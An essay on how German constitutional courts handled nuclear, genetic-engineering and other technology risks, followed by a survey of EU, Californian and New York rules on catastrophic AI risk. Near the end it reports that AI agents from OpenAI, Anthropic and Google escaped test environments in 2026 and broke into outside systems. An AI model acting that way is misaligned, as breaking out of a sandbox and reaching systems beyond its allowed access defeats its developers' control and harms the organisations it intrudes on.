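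In *Das Bundesverfassungsgericht Hüter der Umwelt?*, Wolf describes how this division worked in nuclear law. He cites a count of about 400 sets of rules for nuclear technology, only a dozen or so of them legal provisions. The state's own rules mostly governed procedure, while private and semi-public bodies, in which the reactor industry and the utilities were well represented, set the levels that mattered for safety. Wolf called this "private government". He suspected that the standard of practical reason was just the standard of the practitioners, and called it an empty formula under which their decisions counted as approved in advance. He thought West Germany had so far avoided disaster more because of its engineers and luck than because of law or politics.

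According to Scherzberg's *Risikosteuerung durch Verwaltungsrecht*, Beck also observed that a calculated risk hides the chance that the calculation is wrong. A new technology may have no record of accidents that would reveal the error, and the law must try to prevent the disasters that would provide one.

But the claim that nobody is answerable is exaggerated. A minister answers to parliament for a licence, and the courts annulled the licences for Mülheim-Kärlich and Brunsbüttel because officials had failed to investigate properly. The operator of a German reactor is also liable for nuclear damage without proof of fault, even if it followed the rules. When the Court decided the Kalkar case, the Act limited this liability to a billion marks. Parliament removed the limit in 1985, and since 2002 operators have had to show that up to 2.5 billion euros is available for claims.

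Compensation can make it fairer to impose a risk, because it shifts part of the loss from the victims to the company that earned money from the plant. German law treats vaccination similarly. The state recommends that nearly everyone accept a very small risk, and it compensates the few people who are seriously injured. But people can refuse a recommended vaccine, while those living near a nuclear plant cannot opt out of its risk. A major nuclear accident can also cost far more than any company owns. Tepco, the operator of the Fukushima plant, has paid more than 10 trillion yen in compensation, with large-scale support from the Japanese state. A victim who develops cancer twenty years after an accident may be unable to prove what caused it, and compensation cannot help those who have died.

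Beck's objection therefore shows that a state using the threshold also needs rules about responsibility, and that these rules work much better for a burst pipe than for a catastrophe. It doesn't show that the threshold is wrong. Wolf concluded, much as Benda did, that if parliament can't decide the technical levels, it should at least decide who sets them and by what procedure.

### Refusing a technology also carries risks

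The best argument of the ruling's defenders is probably that refusing nuclear power is not the safe course most of the objections assume it to be. A country without reactors must get its electricity elsewhere, and coal-fired power stations in normal operation kill people every year through air pollution. Nobody asks those victims for their consent either. If each person could veto every risk imposed by others, opponents of reactors and opponents of coal could both use that veto, and the country might end up with neither.

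Scherzberg puts this idea in legal terms by distinguishing the risk of the technology from the risk that the law will misjudge it or do harm by trying to control it. He cites Udo Di Fabio, later a judge of the Constitutional Court, among the lawyers who want the law to take account of its own harmful effects. On this view, residual risk begins where the risks of further precaution exceed the risks it would remove. Scherzberg also mentions a fear that Germany's withdrawal from nuclear energy might reduce safety.

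Unlike the Court's appeal to the limits of knowledge, this definition also covers risks that engineers understand well. But it is no easier to apply, since officials rarely know in advance what a precaution will do. Scherzberg gives the examples of CFCs, PCBs and asbestos, which came into use partly as replacements for more familiar hazards. Nobody recognised the devastating effects of CFCs for 40 years. These examples can be used to argue against hasty regulation, but equally against hastily adopting a new technology because the old one is known to be dangerous.

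Since either choice exposes people to risks they haven't agreed to, somebody has to choose for everyone. A vote by a parliament with a duty to protect life is fairer than a decision by the operator, a ministry or a small group of neighbours. That duty continues after the vote. Benda and colleagues report that a complaint about aircraft noise at Düsseldorf was unsuccessful in the Constitutional Court in January 1981, but that the court thought citizens might, in an extreme case, be able to complain directly to it that the legislature had failed to improve their protection.

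The argument from majority decision has two weak points in the Kalkar case. The first is that it is unclear how much parliament decided. Wolf observes that the Constitutional Court required parliament to regulate sex education in schools, but accepted a twenty-year-old general formula for the dangers of whole generations of reactors. The Bundestag's votes on Kalkar in 1978 and 1982 partly met this criticism, but the Court had not read the constitution as requiring them.

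The second weakness is that the risk doesn't fall equally on "all citizens". A majority has less reason to be careful about a danger it doesn't share. The planners chose Kalkar partly because few people lived nearby. This sensibly reduced the number of people an accident could harm, but it also placed the risk on a group too small to win a vote, while consumers throughout the country would have used the electricity. The plans for Gorleben went further. According to Geulen, they involved closing off 12 square kilometres, banning dairy farming and restricting other livestock within 30 kilometres, and keeping the population below 60 people per square kilometre so that residents could leave quickly in a disaster.

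Such neighbours depend on the courts more than other citizens do, and Geulen feared that the courts were about to help them less. In February 1978 the Federal Administrative Court had dismissed a suit against early permits for a coal-fired power station at Voerde, partly because excavation work could not harm a man living four kilometres away. If judges applied the same reasoning to reactors, he warned, neighbours could challenge a plant effectively only once it was finished. By then the operator would have spent the money, and a court would find it much harder to rule against the plant.

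## Does a new hazardous technology need a statute before it may be used?

Parliament legislated on nuclear energy before Germany's first nuclear power station opened, so people living near a reactor always had a statute to argue about. Genetic engineering reached industrial use before parliament had passed a statute on it. In November 1989 a court in Kassel concluded that nobody could build a plant using the technology until parliament had expressly allowed it. Later courts did not follow this strict rule, but it raised the question of what the law requires when parliament has not yet legislated, which the Kalkar judges never had to answer.

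### An insulin plant without a law

The chemical company Hoechst wanted to use bacteria carrying the right human gene to produce human insulin in Frankfurt for people with diabetes. The Scientist put the project's cost at 40 million dollars and described three stages: producing biomass, extracting proinsulin from it, and turning the proinsulin into insulin. Hoechst received permission for the extraction stage, but environmental groups opposed the plant and the authority soon reversed its decision. Hoechst's chairman, Wolfgang Hilger, called this "terrifying" and "ridiculous".

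West Germany had safety rules for genetic engineering, but they did not bind private companies. A 1993 report by the Bundestag's office of technology assessment, *Biologische Sicherheit bei der Nutzung der Gentechnik* (Gloede, Bechmann and colleagues), traces these rules to guidelines that the US National Institutes of Health issued in 1976. The German version followed in 1978, and the government revised it five times. Drafts of a statute from 1978 and 1979 were never enacted. In 1987 a Bundestag commission of inquiry recommended binding safety rules, but industry and scientists again opposed a statute at first.

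Licensing offices therefore had little guidance. In a 1990 question to the Bundestag, the Greens complained that these offices lacked expertise and had left all biological safety questions to an expert commission at the Federal Health Office. No law defined the commission's powers in licensing, but according to the Greens it had repeatedly acted as the highest authority, including in the Hoechst case. The Greens were hostile to the technology, but critics of nuclear law had made the same complaint about private technical committees.

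On 6 November 1989, the Higher Administrative Court in Kassel ruled for a group of citizen plaintiffs and told Hoechst to stop construction immediately, as the Los Angeles Times' *W. German Gene Plant Blocked* reported.

### How the Kassel judges reached a ban

The court relied mainly on the state's duty to protect life and health, and also on the essentiality doctrine that the Kalkar judges had applied to nuclear energy. Genetic engineering seemed similar because it was new and might endanger people in ways nobody yet understood. Parliament therefore likewise had to decide whether to allow its use, and it had not done so.

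According to Gloede and colleagues, the judges found that neither the Federal Immission Control Act nor any other statute could support a licence for such a plant. The judges concluded that plants using gene technology "may not be constructed and operated" until parliament specifically allowed the technology.

The finding about the licence is easier to defend than the ban. A licence can oblige neighbours to tolerate a hazard, so officials need a statute that covers it. If the Immission Control Act did not cover the hazard, the licence was unlawful, and a company that needed a licence had to stop. But the court's conclusion also applies to a plant for which no statute requires a licence, where no official has taken a decision that could lack a legal basis. The Kalkar judges never dealt with such a plant, because the Atomic Energy Act already prohibited running a reactor without a licence.

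### The freedom to do what no law forbids

Most legal commentators on the decision criticized this step. Wolfgang Graf Vitzthum and Tatjana Geddert-Steinacher, who wrote an opinion for the technology assessment office, thought the court had reversed the liberal presumption of freedom. Under that presumption, the state has to justify forbidding the exercise of a fundamental right, rather than the citizen having to justify exercising it. The Basic Law protects both research and the choice of an occupation, so on this view Hoechst could do whatever no law prohibited, and parliament's silence did not count as a prohibition.

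The objection becomes stronger if one applies the essentiality doctrine, which reserves essential decisions for parliament, to the ban itself. Banning a whole technology severely restricts the rights of people who want to use it, so it is surely an essential decision. The Kassel judges relied on the doctrine to make that decision without parliament.

Gerd Winter and his co-authors, who wrote the office's other legal opinion, defended the ruling and valued it for being so radical. In their view, it made clear that society no longer accepts technical progress as a matter of course, and that a new technology may be released only by a common decision. This is an attractive idea of democracy, but it leaves open which inventions need such a decision. Almost every new process carries some risk, and parliament can't vote on each one in advance.

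Gloede and colleagues also criticise the court for failing to distinguish between the hazards of different technologies or the conditions under which people use them. The scientific debate of the time supports this criticism. Even biologists wary of genetic engineering seldom considered closed-system work with well-studied laboratory strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli* uncontrollable. They were much more worried about releasing altered organisms into the environment.

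The dispute is partly about who has to persuade parliament. If people may use a technology until a law forbids it, its opponents need a majority, and its supporters win whenever parliament does nothing. Under the Kassel rule, the supporters needed the majority instead. Industry and scientists had resisted a statute for years, but they changed their minds because of the Kassel decision, along with European legislation that was already under way and trouble over licences.

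### The Gene Technology Act

The Bundestag passed the Gene Technology Act on 11 May 1990, six months after the decision, and it took effect on 1 July. Gloede and colleagues observe that parliament had rarely passed such a long and controversial law so quickly. Germany would soon have needed legislation anyway, because the European Community had adopted two gene technology directives on 23 April, one on work in closed systems and the other on releases.

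Under the Act, anyone who works with altered organisms must assess the risks beforehand and take the precautions required by the state of science and technology, the same formula as in nuclear law. The Act sorts work in closed systems into four safety levels. A commercial producer needs a licence for its plant even at the lowest level, while a research laboratory at that level only has to notify the authority three months before it starts. An applicant who meets the legal conditions has a right to the licence, unlike a reactor operator.

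Parliament also gave the Act two purposes: to protect people and the environment, and to promote the technology. Environmental groups wanted to delete the second, arguing that nobody had thought of using road traffic law to promote the car industry. The law professor Rudolf Lukes predicted that the promotional purpose would have little effect, and within a few years legal writers agreed that protection clearly came first.

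The Act did not settle how to judge the risk of an organism that had never existed before. Some scientists added up the known risks of its parts, such as the host organism and the inserted gene. Others objected that a gene's effect depends on the genes around it, so the new combination might have properties that nobody could derive from the parts. Supporters of this "synergistic" view often struggled to say exactly which combinations researchers should test, which made their warnings hard to act on or refute.

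### Restrictions without proof of harm

Two decades later the Constitutional Court had to decide how far parliament could restrict the technology while this uncertainty lasted. The state of Saxony-Anhalt challenged 2004 and 2008 amendments to the Act that mainly affected farmers growing genetically modified crops. These farmers must notify a federal register at least three months before sowing. The public can look up the location of each field online, but only people with a justified interest can get the farmer's name and address. Farmers must also take precautions against the spread of their crops, and they can owe compensation if neighbours can no longer sell a harvest as free of genetic engineering.

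The Federal Constitutional Court upheld all of these rules on 24 November 2010 (BVerfGE 128, 1). Its summary of the decision, *Application for judicial review in the matter of the Genetic Engineering Act* (2010), explains that genetic engineering intervenes in the elementary structures of life, and that people can hardly reverse the consequences or limit the spread of altered material once it is in the environment. Because scientists had not yet settled what the long-term effects were, the legislature had a "particular duty of care". Article 20a of the Basic Law, which parliament added after the Kalkar ruling, also requires the legislature to protect natural resources for future generations.

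Parliament may require precautions even after the authorities have approved a genetically modified crop, and it may let officials intervene earlier than ordinary police law would allow. Saxony-Anhalt's side could point out that nobody may market such a crop without an authorisation, so experts have already judged it safe. The Federal Constitutional Court replied that an authorisation is a prediction and can't rule out unforeseen harm.

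The law professor Kluth objected in *Das Gentechnik-Urteil* (2012) that the judges had assumed a "basic risk" in all genetic engineering without scientific evidence of a real hazard. The association InnoPlanta commissioned his study, and he was a judge at Saxony-Anhalt's constitutional court, so he was close to the dispute. But he reasonably argued that where the law sets few standards for the content of a decision, courts should look more closely at how parliament established the facts, and that the Federal Constitutional Court should take the same care with its own account of the science. Administrative courts already review nuclear licences in roughly this way.

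His objection would be more serious if the Court had approved a ban. A register, a duty of care and liability to neighbours burden farmers considerably but leave them free to grow the crop, and unsettled science is a reasonable ground for such measures. The judges also gave the legislature "broad discretion" in a field where both science and society were divided. The ruling allows parliament to act while the science is still uncertain, but it doesn't imply that everyone must stop until parliament acts, which was the Kassel court's conclusion.

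### A complaint about the end of the Earth

In the same year the Constitutional Court dealt with a complaint about a much larger harm. CERN, the European organisation for nuclear research near Geneva, had built the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring in which protons collide at almost the speed of light. According to one theory of gravity, such collisions might create tiny black holes. A German woman living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres away, feared that one would grow and swallow the planet, in the worst case within five years.

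She wanted the courts to make Germany, as a member of CERN, work to limit the collider's energy to that of older machines, at least until experiments had refuted the warning. The administrative court in Cologne rejected her application, and so did the Higher Administrative Court in Münster, which had referred the Kalkar case. On 18 February 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court (2010) declined to hear her complaint (2 BvR 2502/08).

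The judges repeated that the more lives are at risk, the less likely the harm has to be before the state has a legal duty to act. Harm of "apocalyptic" extent must be practically excluded according to the state of science and technology. If specialists discuss a comprehensible way a catastrophe could happen, or at least can't completely exclude one, the state must take suitable precautions and refrain from any part of the activity it carries out itself. Officials who enter unknown territory have a heightened responsibility to collect as much information as they can.

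None of this helped the complainant, because she first had to show that there was a danger at all. The Federal Constitutional Court set out what such a warning needs:

- It must give a coherent account of how the experiment could lead to the harm.
- It must deal with the attempts of other scientists to refute it, at a sufficient technical level.
- It may not rest on general distrust of the laws of physics, or on auxiliary assumptions that contradict well-tested knowledge in the field.
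- Other people must be able to test the alleged chain of causes independently.

Demanding that the state disprove the warning cannot replace any of this. The complainant relied partly on ideas such as an "atto-quasar", which by her own account nobody had published or worked out even in outline. The news report *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) quotes the judges as finding her "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about".

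The size of the harm does not lower this initial requirement. It matters only once the requirement is met, when a greater harm lowers the probability at which the state must act. The judges did make one procedural concession because of the kind of loss she feared, which was to not require her to wait for the main proceedings in the lower courts to end. By then the collider would probably have reached the energy she considered critical, and if she was right, she would have lost her rights for good.

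The two questions are worth separating because, if expected deaths alone decided the matter, a person could stop any project by imagining a large enough disaster and attaching a tiny probability to it. In 2010 about 7 billion people were alive, so a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the Earth would count as about seven deaths, and many people would stop an experiment to prevent seven deaths. But nobody had measured such a probability. The judges cautioned that opponents could use tailor-made warnings to bring down any research they disliked.

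The weakness of the approach is that the experts' reassurance can be wrong. The physicists argued that the collider might not create black holes at all, and that any it did create would evaporate at once according to Stephen Hawking's theory. Even stable ones would be harmless, they argued, because cosmic rays have always caused such collisions in the atmosphere, and because dense stars such as white dwarfs would not exist if tiny black holes could destroy them. Suppose the evaporation argument and the argument from dense stars each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing an error. If the errors are independent, the probability that both arguments fail is 1 in a million. If both arguments depend on the same doubtful assumption, it stays close to 1 in 1,000. Several independent arguments are therefore much better evidence than one, and here the observations of stars did not depend on Hawking's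 theory.

The Federal Constitutional Court distinguished the CERN case from Kalkar. In Kalkar, everyone agreed that a reactor contains deadly radioactivity, and the dispute was about whether engineers could control it. In the CERN case, the government and most of the physicists concerned denied that the danger existed, and the few scientists who thought it possible claimed only that nobody had refuted their models.

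This distinction is convincing for physics, where well-tested theories rule out a great deal. It would be harder to apply in a field without such theories, because specialists there can seldom "completely exclude" a catastrophe. If those words are read literally, the state would have to take precautions against many dangers that nobody can describe well. It would have to do much less if they are read together with the demand for a coherent and testable account. The judges did not have to choose between these readings, because the complaint failed on either one.

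### What parliament must fix for the future

Parliament can also pass a law that leaves too much open, which was the problem in the 2021 climate case (BVerfGE 157, 30). The Climate Change Act of 2019 set binding targets for the first time. Germany had to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 55 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030 (Bodle and Sina, 2021, *The German Federal Constitutional Court's Decision on the Climate Change Act*). The complainants included residents of German islands and the coast, some of them minors (Federal Constitutional Court, 2021).

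The complainants lost on the argument closest to Kalkar, that the state had violated its duty to protect. According to a brief by the Ecologic Institute, the judges found no such violation for the years up to 2030. But the complainants won on a different argument, about their future freedom. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021) states that the Act was incompatible with fundamental rights because it did not sufficiently specify emission reductions from 2031 onwards. In the words quoted by Clean Energy Wire, the Act would "irreversibly offload major emission reduction burdens onto periods after 2030".

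The reasoning depends on a limit to total emissions. One of the complaints put Germany's fair share of the world's remaining carbon dioxide emissions at 3.465 gigatonnes from 2020. At an average of 0.5 gigatonnes a year, this would run out in just under seven years. Almost every part of daily life still causes emissions, so people after that would face drastic restrictions on how they travel, heat and work. Allowing high emissions today therefore already restricts people's freedom later, although they feel the restriction only when it is too late to avoid it.

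The Court required the legislature itself to set the total amounts the country may emit in particular periods. The government could not set them by ordinance, even with the Bundestag's approval, because a vote of approval lacks the public procedure of legislation. Parliament had until the end of 2022 to amend the Act.

This is much stricter than the Kalkar ruling, which let parliament leave the acceptable level of nuclear risk to officials without setting a figure. The difference is justified, at least in part. Officials can measure emissions and add them up, so parliament can set limits on them without knowing much about the technology of 2040. A nuclear accident may never happen, and its probability depends on many details of each plant. But nuclear waste is more like emissions, because today's electricity users leave a predictable amount of it to people who had no vote. If the Court heard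 the Kalkar case now, it might well expect more from parliament on waste than it did in 1978.

### When the police use the technology

A company may act unless a law forbids it, but the police need a statute before they restrict anyone's rights. In practice, the police sometimes get the technology before the statute. The state of Hesse bought Gotham, analysis software from the American company Palantir, in 2017 but did not create a specific legal basis for it until 2018. The software linked several police databases so that officers could search them together for connections between people, places and events. Hesse argued that such links had been missing during the investigation of a series of murders by the neo-Nazi group NSU. By the Court's hearing in December 2022, 2,099 people had access, and officers used the platform in about 14,000 cases a year.

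In about 12,000 of those cases, the police were acting as a precaution against future crimes. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023, BVerfGE 165, 363) found the rules for this use unconstitutional. It declared Hamburg's similar rule void and allowed Hesse to continue only under strict temporary conditions, until 30 September 2023 at the latest.

The judges objected that the two laws hardly limited which data the police could analyse or how. Data about witnesses, victims and other innocent people could go into the system and lead officers to investigate them. An intrusion this serious is normally lawful only if specific facts point to an identifiable danger to something as important as life or the security of the state. If parliament wants the police to act earlier, it must make the intrusion much milder by narrowing the data and the methods.

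Parliament must write the basic limits into the statute, including which collections of data may enter the platform and how far the analysis may be automated. The police can't meet this requirement by configuring the software cautiously. The Court accepted, much as in Kalkar, that technical details change too often for parliament to regulate them all. The authorities may therefore fill in the details, but they must write general rules, publish them, and document how they apply them.

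In 1978 the Federal Constitutional Court expected administrative practice and court judgments to clarify the vague terms of the Atomic Energy Act over time. In 2023 it explained why this doesn't work for secret data analysis. People usually don't learn that the police have analysed their data, so they don't sue, and judges get no chance to clarify the rules. Publication and checks by data protection officers have to make up for the missing lawsuits. The same reasoning would apply to any other hazard that people can't tell they are exposed to.

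The Court also discussed self-learning systems, which it equated with artificial intelligence. These systems can refine the profiles that officers use, or create new ones, and then assess how dangerous a particular person is. As they learn, they can move so far from their original human programming that nobody can check their results, and the state may lose control of the technology. Software from private companies or foreign states adds the risk that outsiders will secretly manipulate it or gain access to the data. The judges were also concerned about discrimination.

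The Court did not ban self-learning systems from police work, but required special procedural safeguards wherever the police use them. If a law lets the police analyse data before there is an identifiable danger, it must expressly exclude these systems. Hamburg's lawmakers had changed "analysis" to "interpretation" in their bill, mainly to signal that no self-learning algorithm would evaluate the content, but the Court evidently did not consider this explicit enough.

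After the ruling, GFF, the civil rights organisation behind the complaints, reported two more cases pending at the Constitutional Court, against rules in Bavaria and Hesse. The judgment left open which safeguards would be sufficient for complex systems, because the complainants had not argued that point in enough detail.

### Can parliament's silence be unlawful?

The critics of the Kassel decision have the better argument about Hoechst's freedom. A duty to get permission before using a technology restricts fundamental rights, so it has to come from parliament. Such a duty is fairly easy to justify under the 2010 ruling on genetic engineering, which lets parliament act before anyone has proved harm. But the critics' argument doesn't show that parliament is free to do nothing.

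The collider decision restates that the state breaches its duty to protect under the Basic Law if it takes no protective measures at all, or only measures that are obviously unsuitable or completely inadequate. Suppose a company develops a process that no licensing law covers, and several specialists publish a coherent and testable account of how it could kill a great many people, though others disagree. Under the collider test, their warning is no longer a mere prophecy, and the state has to take suitable precautions. If parliament had taken none, it would be violating the constitution and a citizen could complain, but the company would still be acting lawfully.

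This answer respects the company's freedom better than the Kassel rule, but it is slow. In the climate case the Court gave parliament about 21 months to repair the law. In the meantime, people who fear a disaster depend mainly on general police law, which lets officials stop a danger without a special statute. The harm must still be likely enough, given its gravity, and a disputed theory may not persuade officials that it is.

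The judges could try to fill the gap by setting temporary conditions, as they did in 2023 for data analysis in Hesse. Those conditions restricted the police, who had no right to use the software without a valid law. Similar court-imposed conditions on a private company would again restrict a citizen's freedom before parliament had decided, which is what critics objected to in the Kassel case.

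## Has any legislature decided how much catastrophic AI risk is acceptable?

Several legislatures have passed laws on the most advanced AI models, but none has decided what probability of catastrophe is acceptable. The European Union, California and New York require the companies that build these models to assess whether the models could cause mass death or comparable harm, but let each company decide how much of that risk is acceptable. The United States has no federal statute on the subject, only voluntary commitments and bills.

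The lack of a numerical risk limit proves little by itself, because the Atomic Energy Act doesn't contain one either. But the Bundestag expressly chose nuclear power, set a strict standard of precaution, and required officials to apply it to each reactor before it could start operating. A fair comparison therefore has to cover whether lawmakers chose to allow the technology, whether they set any level of acceptable risk, and who judges each system.

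### The European Union: risk "judged to be acceptable"

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. According to *AI Act* (2025), a note by the European Parliament's research service, the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, added a chapter on general-purpose models. These models, such as the ones behind chatbots, can do many different tasks.

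The Act forbids a few practices, including some forms of social scoring, and allows other AI under certain conditions. Europe's lawmakers have therefore decided to allow the technology, though less deliberately than the Bundestag allowed nuclear power in 1959. Companies were already selling general-purpose models during the final negotiations, so lawmakers mostly argued about rules for an existing product.

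The Act comes closest to a standard of acceptable risk in its rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications or control medical devices. Under the current text, which the European Commission's *Article 9* page reproduces, the provider of such a system must identify its risks and reduce them until the residual risk of each hazard, and of the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable". The article sets no acceptable level and doesn't specify who decides what is acceptable, but the duty falls on the provider. The provider must also test the system against "probabilistic thresholds" fixed in advance, which it will usually choose itself.

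Article 9 is also less strict than German nuclear law, where technical infeasibility doesn't excuse a missing precaution. A provider only has to reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible". The article also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. A danger that nobody knows how to design away may therefore fall outside it.

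*Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, written while the draft was under negotiation, called the Commission's approach to acceptability unworkable. It supported amendments that would let providers consider what is reasonable and weigh costs against benefits, with more guidance from regulators. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* links the Act's idea of acceptable risk to the principle from British safety law that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable". That principle lets an employer forgo a precaution that would cost far more than it is worth. Reading Article 9 this way would make it easier to apply, but it would leave those interpreting the Act to decide how much money a company must spend to save a life, a question the legislature avoided.

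Nobody has had to apply Article 9 yet. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems to December 2027 and for systems built into regulated products to August 2028.

### Models with systemic risk

The Act covers catastrophic AI risk mainly in its chapter on general-purpose models. It singles out models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk that is specific to the most capable models and could significantly affect the EU market or, for example, public health, public security or society as a whole. The European Commission's *Article 51* page sets out how to identify these models. The law presumes that a model is one of them if its developer used more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps by a computer, to train it.

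*Article 55*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, requires a provider to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. Mitigating a risk means reducing it, so a provider that cuts the chance of a disaster from 1 in 10 to 1 in 20 has mitigated that risk. The Commission could object that this is not enough, but Article 55 sets no level of risk that it could cite.

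A Code of Practice fills in some of the detail. Independent experts led the drafting at the Commission's request, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Companies don't have to sign, but a signatory can use it to show that it complies with Article 55. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives its text. A company that follows it proceeds roughly like this:

1. It identifies the systemic risks of its model. Four kinds always count: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
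2. For each of these it defines measurable tiers, based on what the model can do. At least one tier must lie above the model's present abilities.
3. It explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why this method is sound.
4. It applies the method with a safety margin, because tests may have missed some of the model's abilities and safeguards may fail.
5. If it finds the risk acceptable, it may proceed. If not, it must add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model, and assess the risk again.

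The company must send its reasons to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time it puts the model on the market. It can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends the main reasons by then. The largest difference from Kalkar is that the AI Office doesn't have to approve anything first, whereas Kalkar's operator could not load any fuel until the state's ministers had signed another licence.

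The Code is more definite than German law about when risks must be reassessed. The company has to state in advance which foreseeable conditions would undermine its reasoning, and it must revise the report when one of them occurs or after a serious incident. For its most capable models, it generally has to send an update every six months. The Bundestag's duty to revisit its decision on nuclear power had no such triggers or dates, though it bound an elected body rather than a company.

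The Code also partly addresses Ulrich Beck's complaint that safety law leaves nobody responsible. Signatories must say who inside the company oversees a systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who checks the work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) provides a detailed checklist for this. Naming these people makes it easier to identify who accepted a risk, but that person still works for the company that profits from the model.

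### How companies set their thresholds

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares the safety frameworks of five American and British developers with the Code's rule that a company may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, for example, defines the "severe harm" it is meant to prevent as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars.

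In its framework, OpenAI sorts dangerous abilities into two levels. A model has "High" capability if it could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, for instance by giving a novice real help in producing a known biological weapon. It has "Critical" capability if it could create new ways of causing severe harm. OpenAI promises to have sufficient safeguards before it releases a "High" model, and to have them even during development for a "Critical" one. It says it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

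Anthropic similarly sets a lower threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with new ones. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, it treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would predict a sudden jump in ability.

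Thresholds of this kind describe what a model can do, and reaching one triggers more safeguards. They don't specify how much risk may remain with those safeguards in place. If 10,000 people a year ask a model for help with a weapon and the safeguards stop 99.9 per cent of them, ten still get help. Whether that is tolerable depends on how many of the ten could build and use the weapon, and how many people it would kill. A company can call its safeguards sufficient without publicly answering either question.

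Tiers based on an AI's abilities can be tested, as the Code requires. Engineers at Biblis B had failure rates for pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable records for AI catastrophes, so a stated probability might be little more than a guess. After testing an AI's abilities, a company still has to make the final judgement about risk.

### What the Commission can do, and the dispute over testing

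Only the Commission enforces these rules, and it has had full powers to do so since 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Under Article 93, it can ask a provider to reduce a risk when its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 93*). It can also ask the provider to withdraw or recall the model.

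Officials could use these strong powers to develop a stricter standard case by case, as German authorities did with "necessary precaution", but they need staff to do it. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 staff. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had asked for 100 in the AI safety unit.

The first big dispute is about models that companies are still testing. In summer 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. An Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations during tests. Google later reported that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies, according to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*.

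The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports his comment and an unnamed Commission official's reply that the Act becomes enforceable once an escaped model affects the EU market. The Commission told Soares that the duties apply more broadly, from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement.

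The text gives some support to both sides. Article 55 requires providers to deal with systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", which would make little sense if the duties began only at release. But the exclusion is also clear. The two provisions are consistent if a company that eventually sells a model is accountable for how it developed it. On that reading, though, the Act would not cover a model that the company never sells, however dangerous it is. If the official is right that an escape brings a model under the Act, some of these models would be covered, but only after the harm has begun.

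An AI model may already be dangerous when training ends. Nuclear regulators rarely have this problem, because a reactor without fuel can't melt down. The Code requires its signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to decide whether the risk is acceptable before they continue development, but the Code is voluntary and companies can leave it.

On 14 October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, announced that the AI Office had requested information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Formal investigations could open that month or in January, according to Stanciuc (2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

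### California and New York: a number for the harm

California's legislature wrote numbers into its definition of catastrophic AI risk. Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

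The 50-person threshold sets how severe the harm must be but doesn't limit how likely it may be. The statute treats a risk of killing 60 people the same as a risk of killing 60 million, because both count as catastrophic. It has no equivalent of the German rule that the chance of harm must shrink as the possible harm grows.

The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. Its main duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above 500 million dollars. They must publish and follow a framework that sets out which thresholds they use to identify dangerous abilities and how they reduce the risk. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to a million dollars for each violation.

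A developer complies with SB 53 even if its threshold is lax, as long as it publishes the threshold and keeps to it. Lawmakers evidently relied on publicity to discourage lax thresholds, since researchers, customers and journalists can compare companies' frameworks. A company that breaks its own rules faces a penalty. But the people who would bear the risk have no say in the threshold, and nobody in government has to judge whether a model is safe enough to release.

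Both states nearly adopted a stricter rule. In 2024 California's legislature passed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have forbidden a developer to release a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in dangerous settings. In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with a similar ban, covering harm to at least 100 people or a billion dollars of damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to the law California had enacted. The rewritten act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, omits the ban.

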